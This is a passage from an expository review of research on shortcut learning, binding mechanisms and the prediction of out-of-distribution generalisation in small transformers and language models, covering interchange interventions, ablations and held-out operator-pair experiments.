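Runs differed widely from the averages. For the design with two layers and two heads, the standard deviation was 1,331 epochs, more than the average. One robust head wasn't enough for a model to generalise, since seven runs of that design had one and never did.

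Throughout, accuracy on the shortcut-consistent set stayed close to 100%, apart from brief dips in a few runs. That set behaves like a dev set with a coverage of 1, so accuracy on it doesn't show when a model learns the intended rule. A dev set drawn from the training mixture would have a coverage of 0.9, so accuracy would rise from about 90% to 100% if a model switched from the shortcut to the sum.

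Surprisingly, the two-layer, two-head models never generalised when the shortcut was right on only half the training examples and so had no predictive value. Chou and Hoang's explanation is that once a model has mastered the shortcut, it has almost no loss left on the examples that fit it, so the exceptions dominate further training. They call this shortcut saturation, which is different from the saturation of dev scores. At the end of training, the training signal from the exceptions was about 17 times as strong as that from the other examples in the two-layer, two-head models, and about nine times as strong in one-layer, one-head models that kept using the shortcut.

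A ratio of nine isn't much evidence for the explanation, because any model that has stopped improving would show roughly that ratio. With nine ordinary examples for every exception, the two groups cancel out only if each exception has nine times the effect of an ordinary example. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence about mechanisms as correlational. The advantage of a second layer also reversed on one of their four main tasks, where the best one-layer design generalised in half its runs and no two-layer design did so in more than 27%.

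There is more direct evidence that models can go back to a shortcut. When Chou and Hoang increased weight decay, a training setting that keeps shrinking the network's weights, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs still got every adversarial example right at some point. Fifteen of them later fell back to nearly pure shortcut behaviour, and only six kept the intended rule. With the original setting, a one-layer run got all but one of the 2,048 adversarial examples right (99.95%) near epoch 2,400, then fell to 3%. Anyone running an interchange intervention on a copy of that model saved at its peak would have found a procedure that the finished model no longer used.

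## Retrieval by position or by content

Wu and colleagues' model still relied on a shortcut that worked for 16-line programs but often failed on shorter or longer ones. Buzeta and colleagues found a similar dependence on length. The transformers they tested answered perfectly about lists of up to eight coloured shapes but got most questions wrong on longer lists. These models found the answer by its position in the list. After further training on pictures, they found it by content and did much better.

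### From a colour to a label

Each input begins with a list of coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle. A second list, in its own random order, labels each shape, with the triangle as item B and the circle as item A. The question names only a colour. If it is red, the model has to get from red to the circle, and from the circle to item A.

Buzeta and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on texts with two to eight shapes, using four random seeds. All four runs reached 100% in-distribution accuracy. On longer lists they averaged 37.2%, well above chance, since a random choice among the labels in the text would be right at most one time in nine. The standard error was 4.0 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 8 points between runs. This variation was not visible in the dev scores, which were the same for every run.

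They then continued training the same models, replacing the first list with a picture of the shapes. An image encoder, already trained to process pictures, turned each picture into vectors that the transformer read like tokens. Later stages brought the text lists back. Combining the four text models with three encoders gave 12 runs, and they left out one that diverged. The other 11 averaged 69.5% on longer text lists.

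According to the paper, none of this training used a context of more than eight objects. Its appendix describes one stage as raising "context capacity" to 32 items, but this presumably refers to the number of different labels.

### A pair of texts that separates the mechanisms

To find out how the models retrieved their answers, Buzeta and colleagues used a method that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had developed for language models. It distinguishes three mechanisms. Suppose a text lists who loves what, its fourth statement is "Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves.

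- Positional binding finds that Tim is in the fourth statement and retrieves the food there.
- Lexical binding carries the name "Tim" forward and retrieves the food that goes with that name. Buzeta and colleagues call this symbolic binding, because a model can match the content of pictures in the same way.
- Reflexive binding first obtains a pointer to the answer itself, the word "tea", and then follows the pointer to that word.

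A model may need reflexive binding when the answer comes earlier in the statement than the word mentioned in the question. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the answer is "Tim", which comes before "tea" in the statement. The vector at "Tim" can't contain information about a later word, so the model can't find it by matching on "tea". But the vector at "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can retrieve when it processes the question.

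On an ordinary text, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so accuracy can't distinguish them while they work. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of texts in which they lead to different answers after an interchange intervention. This is one of their pairs:

| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Statement 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
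| Statement 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Statement 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

The researcher saves the vector at the last token of the second text, just before the layer where the model retrieves the food, and puts it in the same place in the run on the original text. The vector now comes from a question about Ann, but the statements are those of the original text:

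| Mechanism | What the saved vector carries | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second statement" | jam, because the second statement is now "Joe loves jam" |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale, because Ann loves ale in the original text |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie, because the word also occurs in the original text |
| None of these (the swap has no effect) | nothing the model uses | tea |

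"Pie" is also the correct answer to the second text, so the saved vector might simply contain the answer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", which doesn't occur in the original. After the same swap, the model did not answer "cod", but it did when they made the swap one layer later. So at the earlier layer the vector holds a pointer, which can't retrieve a word that is missing from the original text.

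### Language models use a mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine language models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 statements. All nine combined retrieval by position with retrieval by content. Retrieval by position dominated at the beginning and end of a list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of one Gemma model's answers after the swap. Many of the other answers came from statements near the one the position indicated.

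Lexical and reflexive binding made up for this imprecision. The models relied mainly on lexical binding when the answer was the last item in its statement, and mainly on reflexive binding when it was the first. For the Gemma model, one formula added a broad peak around the indicated position to sharp peaks for the other two mechanisms. It predicted the answer probabilities closely, with an average similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula with only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every statement as equally likely.

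The balance also depends on how a model represents position. Most recent language models use rotary encoding, which rotates a token's vectors by an angle that grows with its position, so that attention can depend on the distance between two tokens. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) applied the same intervention to 22 models. Positional binding had the largest share in all 13 models that use the same rotary encoding in every layer, while either lexical or reflexive binding had the largest share in all nine that vary the encoding between layers.

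Those models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models trained with the same settings. The ratio of positional binding to the other two mechanisms was 0.30 when every layer used rotary encoding and could attend to the whole text. Limiting half of the layers to nearby tokens gave a ratio of 0.40, and also removing position encoding from the other half gave 0.14. The third model was better than the first at finding several relevant items in a long text, but worse at telling similar keys apart. Retrieval by content can therefore fail too, but on different inputs, such as a list with two easily confused names.

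### What each shape model learned

Buzeta and colleagues also trained some models with noise tokens. They put 100 meaningless tokens between each coloured shape and the next, and prevented the model from attending to them. The noise adds no information, but it moves the shapes much further apart. These are the results for all four kinds of training:

| Training | Accuracy on longer text lists | Standard error | Main mechanism |
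|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% | 4.0 points | Positional |
| Text, then noise tokens | 57.5% | 6.8 points | Positional, with some symbolic |
| Pictures, then text again | 69.5% | 3.3 points | Symbolic |
| Pictures, text, then noise tokens | 83.6% | not given | Symbolic |

Blocking attention between particular tokens showed how the positional models get from "red" to item A. At the word "circle" in the second list, the model looks up the same word in the first list and records its place there, say first. It then copies that place to the label next to "circle", item A. At "red" in the question, the model looks up "red" in the first list and also records first place, then returns the label whose place matches. The model never represents the circle as red. Linear probes could read these places from the model's vectors, but not the colour at the token for the shape.

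This procedure doesn't depend on which colour goes with which shape, so it should work for a pairing that never occurred in training. It is therefore an algorithmic binding mechanism for lists of up to eight objects and a shortcut for longer ones. A held-out set of new colour-shape pairings, in lists of no more than eight objects, would probably not have exposed the shortcut.

In the models trained on pictures, the shape token does take up the colour. Some of these models then pass the colour on to the label and match it with the colour in the question. Others use the colour in the question to find the shape, then use the shape to find its label. Both methods are symbolic because they match colours or shapes rather than positions.

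All four text-only runs were positional, although the layer where the mechanism appeared varied from layer 5 in one run to layer 11 in another. The picture-trained runs were all symbolic, whichever image encoder they used. The seed and the encoder affected only whether these runs learned to bind by colour or by shape. The kind of training therefore determined whether a run retrieved by position or by content, whereas in the BERT experiment the seed alone made a large difference to how models handled swapped sentences.

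Buzeta and colleagues hypothesize that pictures have this effect because a red circle can appear anywhere in a picture, so its position doesn't predict its label. They leave it to later work to find out which property of pictures matters.

The study began with the observation that language models with added vision sometimes beat the text-only models they were built from, even on text. On one retrieval task, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% and Qwen3-8B scored 62.6%. In three generations of Qwen models, the version with vision also had a higher ratio of symbolic to positional binding. The ratio rose from 1.82 to 2.46 in Qwen 3, but only by about 0.1 in the two earlier generations. This evidence is weaker than that from the small models because the released versions may differ in other parts of their training.

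### Longer lists and unfamiliar positions

The shape experiment tests longer contexts, not held-out combinations. In the text format that Buzeta and colleagues used, an input with eight shapes has 43 tokens and one with 32 shapes has 163. A longer list therefore includes token distances and list positions, such as ninth and tenth, that the model has never encountered. Poor accuracy might come from these new distances and positions rather than from the way the model links colours to labels.

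The noise tokens test the effect of distance. Eight shapes separated by seven gaps of 100 tokens stretch the input to about 740 tokens, far more than a list of 32 shapes needs. Training on such inputs raised the text-only models from 37.2% to 57.5%, so unfamiliar distances probably caused a good part of their errors. But the noisy inputs still contain at most eight shapes, so the control doesn't test whether a model can count past eight.

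Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated the effect of the number of statements from that of text length in language models by padding shorter lists with filler sentences until they were as long as a list of 20 statements. The balance of retrieval mechanisms still depended mainly on the number of statements. This suggests that having more objects makes the task harder in itself, at least for pre-trained models.

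The accuracy scores don't show how much the pictures helped. The 12-point gap between 57.5% and 69.5% could be partly luck, since its standard error is about 7.6 points if the runs are treated as independent. According to the appendix, picture training also started from models already trained with noise tokens. If so, about 20 of the 32 points between 37.2% and 69.5% came before the models had processed any pictures. The other 12 came from the combination of pictures, extra text training and an auxiliary task.

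The interventions showed that models trained with noise but without pictures still retrieved mainly by position, so exposure to longer distances wasn't enough to change their mechanism. A final round of noise training raised the picture-trained models' score from 69.5% to 83.6% without changing how they retrieved. Unfamiliar distances therefore seem to cause errors even in a model that retrieves by content, so a low score on long lists doesn't show that a model relies on position.

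There is also a mathematical reason why retrieval by position can become harder as inputs grow. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, analysed a simple attention head with rotary encoding that uses a single rotation angle. Each of the n positions in the input corresponds to a direction on a circle, so at least two of them are no more than 2π/n apart. If the head points exactly at one of these two, it gives that position a score of 1 and the other a score of at least cos(2π/n). The difference between them is at most

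1 − cos(2π/n) ≈ 2π²/n².

Doubling the input length cuts this limit to about a quarter, which makes neighbouring positions harder to tell apart. A head that matches symbols doesn't have to distinguish every position, and if it uses no rotation, the limit on its score difference doesn't shrink with length.

Urrutia and colleagues then trained one transformer to jump back by a given number of places and another to follow matching letters. The letter-matching model stayed above 90% on inputs up to 53 times as long as those in training, while the jumping model barely generalized to longer inputs. They found the same contrast in GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched off. On sequences of 100 symbols, all three scored below 10% on a simplified number task and above 65% on the letter task. However, these experiments compare two different tasks, so they don't directly compare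 two ways of solving the same task.

Some positional rules work on longer inputs. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) describes small transformers trained on inputs of at most 16 tokens to copy the token three places back. At 48 tokens, accuracy was still 100% with rotary encoding but fell to 37% with a separately learned vector for each position. Copying from a fixed distance is also easier than finding the twentieth item in a list, so whether a positional rule works on longer inputs depends on both the rule and the encoding.

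### Verdicts that behaviour does not decide

An intervention can also mislead, for example if the swapped vector puts the model into a state that never occurs naturally. Cao and Wang (2026), in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, propose fixed rules for deciding what such evidence shows. They apply the rules to T5, a pre-trained transformer, which they fine-tuned to translate sentences into formulas that name the agent and the theme, much as in COGS. The question is whether the model represents who fills which role and uses that information to produce the formula. There are four possible verdicts:

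| Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Causal use | The roles can be read from the model's vectors, and changing them alters the output more than control changes do |
| Present only | The roles can be read, but there isn't enough evidence that the model uses them |
| Unsupported | The evidence that the roles are represented at all is weak or unstable |
| Undetermined | The evidence is incomplete, contradictory or too close to call |

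The fine-tuned model got every held-out sentence right, including passive sentences with a relative clause, a combination that never occurred in training. Cao and Wang still give behaviour at most 4% of the weight in the decision, because a shortcut can also produce correct outputs. They use the score mainly to confirm that there is a success to explain. Removing the score from the calculation did not change accuracy on their control models.

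One group of seven matched sentences shows how the rules work. Transferring the role information between sentences had an effect of 0.512, compared with 0.181 for the strongest of the controls, which included transferring information about the wrong role. The difference of 0.331 exceeded the required 0.245. The group also passed the checks for unnatural states and for effects on the wrong sentences. The result therefore counted as causal use, even though the model had translated one of the seven sentences incorrectly.

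The verdict for the normally trained model was "causal use" with all five training seeds. When Cao and Wang cut the connection through which the output half of the network reads the input half to a quarter of its strength, the verdict changed to "present only". The verdict was "unsupported" for a model trained on 128 examples instead of 448, and "undetermined" for two other variants.

Six further control models tested the rules themselves, with two built for each verdict (causal use, present only and unsupported). The rules gave the intended verdict for five of the six, or 83%. With so few controls, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to over 99%. The rules misclassified one present-only model as causal use, which overstates what the model does.

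A larger test had 41 cases, including 34 where the model was known not to use the information in question. The full rules gave one false finding of causal use among those 34. Treating any readable information as used would have given 13 false findings, and trusting interventions without the additional checks would have given seven false findings, so interchange results from studies with fewer controls call for some caution. The full rules also detected all seven real cases of causal use, but gave no result for six of the 41 cases.

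Cao and Wang tested only T5 models on artificial sentences, and their protocol can test only mechanisms already proposed. It also doesn't fully separate position from content. One of its measures compares how accurately a probe reads a word's role with how accurately it reads the word's position. The result counts in favour of binding even if the probe is up to about nine points more accurate on position.

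## Parentheses and questions: predicting the rule from inside the model

Cao and Wang's protocol tests whether a model uses a piece of information to produce its answers. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) instead looked inside models processing ordinary inputs for signs that predict how they will treat a kind of input they have never seen. Such a sign can be useful even if the model doesn't rely on it.

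### Two rules that fit every training string

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses true or false. Two rules fit the training data. The counting rule labels a string true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires the parentheses to pair up properly.

Both rules can be checked with a running balance, which goes up by 1 at each opening parenthesis and down by 1 at each closing one. The counting rule requires the balance to end at zero, and the nesting rule also requires that it never fall below zero.

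| String | Running balance | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | true | training and dev sets |
| `)(((` | −1, 0, 1, 2 | false | false | training and dev sets |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | true | false | test set only |

Half of the training and dev strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither. The rules conflict only on strings like `())(`, and Li and colleagues put 1,000 of these in a separate test set. They scored it by the nesting rule, so a model that checks nesting perfectly gets 100% and a model that only counts parentheses gets 0%.

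This experiment tests which of two rules a model learns. It doesn't test binding, since there is no item to link to a value, and neither rule is wrong. It is relevant here because both rules score 100% on any dev set from this source, and all 270 models reached at least 99%. Predicting which rule a model learned therefore requires something other than dev accuracy.

### What the 270 models learned

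The models had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three settings for weight decay. Li and colleagues trained each of the 18 designs 15 times, with different initial weights and data orders. Depth made a large difference to the scores on conflicting strings:

| Layers | Models | Exactly 0% (pure counting) | At least 90% (close to nesting) |
|---|---|---|---|
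| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

Li and colleagues grouped the models by their answers to the conflicting strings and found a counting cluster, a nesting cluster and a small third cluster that they hadn't planned for. The 18 models in the third cluster, all with one layer and no weight decay, labelled a conflicting string true if it began with an opening parenthesis and false otherwise, and so scored about 55%.

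These 18 models can't be relying on the first symbol alone on the dev set, because that rule labels every true string correctly but only half of the false ones. It would score 75%, and the models scored at least 99%. Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned the first-symbol rule early in training and later learned to suppress it on familiar strings, but use it again on conflicting ones. Many one-layer models that ended up counting seem to have gone through a similar phase. If this is right, a model can contain a procedure that dev accuracy doesn't reveal, because the model doesn't use it on any dev item.

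Only three models labelled every conflicting string as the nesting rule requires, and the three-layer models' scores spread over almost the whole range. These results don't fit neatly with Li and colleagues' interpretation of the clusters as evidence that a model either follows a rule or doesn't. Scores also depended on the random seed, as they did for the hundred BERT runs. Changing only the initial weights or only the data order often moved the score on conflicting strings by ten points or more, and at the extreme by more than 90.

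### The same choice in English questions

In a second experiment, 79 larger transformers, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters, turned statements into yes/no questions. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", the model must produce a question beginning "Does my dog like". It could move the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or move the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule). In all the training and dev sentences, these are the same word.

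For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" All 79 models had the same design, differed essentially only in seed, and reached perfect dev accuracy, yet they split into a linear and a hierarchical cluster.

### Attention heads that reveal the rule

A model that follows the nesting rule has to detect when the balance falls below zero. Li and colleagues call each token where the balance is below zero a violation, so `)(((` has one violation, at its first token. They then looked at how each attention head distributes its attention at the end of the string, where the model produces its label.

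A head tracks violations on a string if it gives every violation more attention than every other token, or gives every violation less. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the dev strings that contain both violations and other tokens. The test uses no conflicting strings, because many of the false strings in the dev set contain violations.

Nearly all the hierarchical heads were of two types:

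- A violation-detecting head gives more attention to violations. On `)(((`, it favours the first token.
- A sign-matching head favours whichever kind of token the string ends with. The last token of `)(((` is not a violation, so the head favours the last three tokens. On `()))`, which ends with two violations, it favours those two.

Hierarchical heads never occurred in a model's first layer, so one-layer models had none. Among the 180 deeper models, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on the conflicting strings. But only 68% of the models that scored above 50% had such a head, so finding one predicts a model's score much better than not finding one.

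Li and colleagues also tested the predictor on models not used to fit it. They used 150 random models for fitting and 120 for testing, and repeated this 50 times. In a harder version, they held out all 30 models with a particular combination of depth and weight decay. The scores below are the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen model from the nesting cluster above one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance.

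| Predictor | Random held-out models | Unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the first column, a model's settings predict its rule better than its internals do. Depth and weight decay largely determine the rule, and a third of the models have one layer and never learn nesting. But the settings are almost useless for predicting the rule for an unfamiliar combination, and they can't distinguish two seeds of the same design. Attention patterns still have some predictive value in both cases. In each combination of depth and weight decay that produced both high and low scores, models with a hierarchical head tended to score higher than those without one.

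The five statistics are general summaries not specific to nesting, such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. They still predict slightly better than the hierarchical heads, but using them requires fitting them on other models whose answers to conflicting strings are already known.

For the English questions, Li and colleagues looked in the first three layers for heads that, just before the question begins, put more than 20% of their attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of dev sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head, and 76% of those 59 followed the hierarchical rule. That is only about nine percentage points above the overall rate. The published figures imply that about 53 of all 79 models (67%) followed the rule, including about eight of the 20 without such a head (40%).

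The test itself may be part of the reason. In every dev sentence, the main clause's auxiliary is also the first auxiliary, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would pass. Attention patterns recorded on dev data can therefore be as ambiguous as the dev score. The parenthesis test avoids this problem because a model that only counts doesn't need to separate violations from other tokens.

### Predictive features and causal features

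A feature is predictive if models that have it tend to behave in a certain way, and causal if changing it changes that behaviour. To test whether the hierarchical heads were causal, Li and colleagues ablated a model's attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all tokens up to the current position. They left the rest of the model intact and tested it again.

Models with violation-detecting heads did worse on conflicting strings after this change, as expected if those heads help with nesting. Models with sign-matching heads did better, so their attention patterns had been suppressing the nesting rule, even though models with such heads were more likely to follow it. Replacing each head's attention with its average pattern, or changing one head at a time, gave the same result.

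A feature can predict that a model has learned a rule and still work against that rule. Suppose that training teaches some models to nest and, as a side effect, gives them an attention head that lowers their score from 90% to 85%. Models that never learned to nest lack the head and score 10%. The head's presence then predicts a high score very well, even though removing it raises the score.

Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a by-product of this kind or a part that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. The definition fits the second explanation. Every conflicting string ends with a balance of zero, which isn't a violation, so a sign-matching head attends more to tokens that aren't violations and less to the ones that show the string isn't nested.

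Li and colleagues found this suppression when they sorted heads by their behaviour on the conflicting strings, but when they sorted them by their behaviour on dev strings, as the prediction does, ablation tended to lower the score for both types. A head can change type between the two sets, and a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on dev strings consistently favoured violations on conflicting ones. The experiment therefore shows that a predictive feature can suppress the rule it predicts, but not that the heads detected on dev data usually do. In the question models, ablation changed hierarchical behaviour by less than one percentage point on average, and all 59 models kept their perfect dev accuracy.

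### Ablation tests on dev data

In the parenthesis models, ablating all the attention patterns lowered dev accuracy by only 0.6% on average. On conflicting strings, the same ablation had large effects in many models. The two effects were only weakly correlated across models, at 0.24.

Dev accuracy can't show whether the patterns matter for detecting bad nesting, because the counting rule is enough to label every dev string correctly. A head that attends equally to all tokens can apply this rule. It averages over the tokens, and if each opening parenthesis contributes +1 and each closing one −1, the average is zero exactly when the counts match. A model could therefore lose all its ability to detect bad nesting and still have nearly perfect dev accuracy, and a researcher with only dev data would have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered.

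However, a model can sometimes track nesting with equal attention. Wen and colleagues (2023) showed that equal attention is enough to check whether parentheses balance. One layer can compute the running balance at each token, and the next can check whether that balance was ever negative. This may be how models with sign-matching heads improved after ablation.

Li and colleagues propose that models contain backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar data but become unreliable on other data. Whatever the reason, an ablation that leaves dev accuracy unchanged shows only that the model can answer the dev items without the ablated part. To find out what that part does on other inputs, the researcher has to repeat the ablation on inputs where the rules give different answers.

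### Causal features in a language model

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about causal features. They mainly studied one trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to predict whether each of its answers was right. In one of their five tasks, the model has to determine whether an item's price lies between two limits.

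Their best method requires knowing in advance where the model stores an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. They take the stored result from the model's run on a new question and use interchange interventions to put it into runs on questions the model has already answered correctly. If the answers to those questions change as the stored result implies, they predict that the model's answer to the new question is also right. They don't need the new question's correct answer to make this prediction.

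Huang and colleagues compared this with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the vector at the last token of the prompt. On the 0.5-to-1 scale used above, these were the scores for the price task:

| Predictor | Usual currency format | Changed currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Copying the intermediate result | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe is a better choice than the causal method when the format stays the same. But the causal method was the best predictor in eight of ten format changes across the five tasks. It did no better than the model's own confidence on ordinary multiple-choice exam questions, where researchers know little about the mechanism.

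Some vectors in early layers had a strong causal effect on the answer but predicted its correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

These results are compatible with those on parentheses because Huang and colleagues compared different answers from one model, while Li and colleagues compared different models. A by-product of learning a rule can be informative only when the comparison is between models. Huang and colleagues didn't use dev accuracy as a baseline. It is one number for the whole model, so it can't separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

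### Training dynamics and symmetry

In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) looked for warning signs while training small image classifiers to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A coloured pixel in the corner of every training image indicated the correct class, so this shortcut had a coverage of 1. In many runs, accuracy on images without the pixel at first kept pace with accuracy on the training source, and only later fell behind.

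Monin tried to predict whether a lasting gap of more than five points would open within the next 200 training steps. The predictor used nine quantities from the last 100 steps, including the training loss, the model's confidence and the size of its weight changes. It was right in 71% to 74% of cases. Guessing would be right in 50%, and using only the number of training steps did no better. The predictor was right in only 58% of cases when applied to a different kind of network without retraining, although a version limited to confidence and similar measures was right in 65%.

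Monin didn't test accuracy on new source images as a rival predictor. The nine quantities did include accuracy on the training batches, which over 100 steps comes close to accuracy on new source images. Without training accuracy and training loss, the predictor was still right in 67% to 71% of cases. But Monin used accuracy on clean images to select the runs the predictor learned from, so someone with no clean images couldn't have built it.

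In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) used the symmetries of a task as a sign of generalisation. A network that has learned addition should give the same answer for 3 + 5 as for 5 + 3, and one that has learned distances in a graph should give distances that add up along a shortest path. They measured how much a network's predictions broke such rules in modular arithmetic, graph distances and comparisons, with 20 runs per task. Runs with violations above a certain level had memorised their training examples but had not yet generalised. Once violations fell below that level, runs reliably reached perfect test accuracy.

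That test accuracy is in-distribution accuracy, so Hwang and Park predicted the dev score and had no reason to compare their measure with it. Their results don't show whether symmetry could separate runs that all score 100%. In the parenthesis task it could, but only with new inputs. The counting rule ignores order, so a counting model gives `(())` and `())(` the same label. Checking for that symmetry means running the model on `())(`, a string on which the two rules already conflict.

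### A direct comparison with dev accuracy

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) studied 48 image classifiers and compared their predictor with accuracy on validation data from the training source. On the PACS benchmark, for example, the classifiers learned from three kinds of picture, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, and had to recognise the same objects in a fourth, such as cartoons.

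For each kind of picture and each class of object, Banerjee and colleagues extracted a circuit, the small network of neurons and connections that leads the model to that class. Their score rises when the circuits for one class resemble each other across kinds of picture, and falls when circuits for different classes do. It needs no pictures of the fourth kind. This is how well it ranked the classifiers by their accuracy on new kinds of picture, where 1 would be a perfect ranking:

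| Benchmark | Circuit alignment | Source validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Office-Home | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| DomainNet | 0.79 | 0.62 |

Circuit alignment did better than source validation accuracy on all three benchmarks, but source validation accuracy was still useful. The 48 classifiers differed in architecture, training objective and regularisation, so their source scores could reflect real differences between them, unlike the scores of the parenthesis models. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well circuit alignment would separate seeds of one design with equal dev scores. Circuit alignment also needs training data from several sources. With only one, the correlation fell to between about 0.39 and 0.52.

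Circuit alignment was modestly better than source validation accuracy for choosing a model. When the new pictures were cartoons, a researcher who tested classifiers in order of circuit alignment would have found the best one within the first five, compared with the first seven in order of source validation accuracy.

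## Operator pairs: what a held-out score shows

Researchers judged the predictors described above, from attention heads to circuit alignment, by how well they predicted a model's score on inputs unlike the training data. But that score can depend heavily on which combination the researcher leaves out of training, and a model can score high without having learned the general rule.

In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained small transformers to work out which two operators link a set of numbers. Five of the seven operators (AND, OR, XOR, NAND and NOR) combine two numbers one binary digit at a time, and the other two shift a number's binary digits left or right. The seven operators form 7 × 7 = 49 ordered pairs. The model received five whole numbers and wrote out a derivation that named both operators and gave the intermediate values.

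The researchers held out each of the 49 operator pairs in turn and trained on the other 48, with about 3,000 examples per pair and three random seeds per held-out pair. They made every operator equally common in first and second place. When "XOR then OR" was held out, the training data therefore still included many chains with XOR in first place and many with OR in second place, but none with both.

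Accuracy on the seen chains was between 88% and 94% whichever pair was missing. Accuracy on the missing pair varied far more, as four of the cases show:

| Removed pair | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Best interpolation baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR then OR | 70.4% | 74.0% | 75.2% | 73.2% | 13.8% |
| AND then left shift | 50.8% | 60.2% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| NAND then OR | 37.0% | 47.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% | 3.2% |
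| Right shift then XOR | 30.4% | 35.0% | 19.2% | 28.2% | 7.2% |

The baseline is kernel ridge regression, which predicts a new case from its similarity to the training examples. Over all 49 pairs, it averaged 4.3% and the transformers averaged 41.8%. The transformers' means on individual pairs ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%. They averaged 52.8% on the four pairs in the table, so the table makes their overall performance look better than it was.

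Two other baselines scored 0% on every pair. At least one of them, a nearest-neighbour method, could not have scored higher, because it copies its answer from similar training examples and no training example has the removed pair as its answer. Picking one of the 49 pairs at random would score about 2%.

### One pair worked by hand

A smaller version of the puzzle shows what the model has to infer. Take only three operators. In each binary place, AND gives 1 if both digits are 1, OR gives 1 if at least one is, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. The first operator combines 6 (110) and 3 (011), and the second combines the result with 4 (100). The nine possible pairs give these final results:

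| First operator, and its result | Then XOR | Then OR | Then AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR: 101, or 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| OR: 111, or 7 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| AND: 010, or 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If the final result is 5, the operators must be XOR then OR. Someone who had never seen that pair could still name it by trying all nine pairs, as long as they knew what each operator does on its own. But if the result is 6, both "AND then XOR" and "AND then OR" fit, and a model trained on only one of them would probably name that one.

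Another baseline used a search of this kind, which estimated what each operator does from the seen chains and then tried every pair. On seven removed pairs, its accuracy was between 99.2% and 100%. The 48 remaining pairs therefore contain enough information to identify the missing one if the solver assumes that an operator does the same thing in every chain. The transformer had to learn this assumption, as Ootani's models would have had to learn that "right" means the same in every question.

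### Why some pairs are harder

The researchers attribute the differences to how tightly the remaining chains constrain the missing one. If a model represents an operator slightly wrongly, it will make mistakes on other chains that contain that operator, and training will correct the error. They say XOR and OR share many such chains. Right shift, however, discards the last binary digit, so 6 (110) and 7 (111) both become 3 (11). An approximate version of the operator can therefore work on the seen chains but fail on the missing pair.

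In support of this account, removing the intermediate values from the derivations left fewer steps to check during training and lowered mean accuracy from 73.2% to 29.1% on XOR then OR and from 28.2% to 6.1% on right shift then XOR. Replacing the operators' usual symbols with arbitrary letters made little difference.

But the account fits the four cases only loosely. OR and NAND discard information as well. If one number has a 1 in some place, OR gives 1 there whatever the other number has. XOR discards nothing, since you can recover either number from the result and the other number. "NAND then OR" should therefore lose more information than "right shift then XOR", yet the models did nearly twice as well on "NAND then OR".

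The researchers suggest that the hardest pairs, such as OR then AND at 12.3%, are hard because their operators have similar truth tables, which list an operator's output for each combination of digits. OR and AND agree on two of the four combinations. But XOR and OR agree on three, and XOR then OR was the easiest pair.

The search baseline also scored 99.8% on right shift then XOR and 100% on OR then AND. So the seen chains gave enough information to solve these pairs, at least for a solver that treats each operator as a separate, reusable part. The pairs were just harder for this kind of network, and nobody has fully worked out why.

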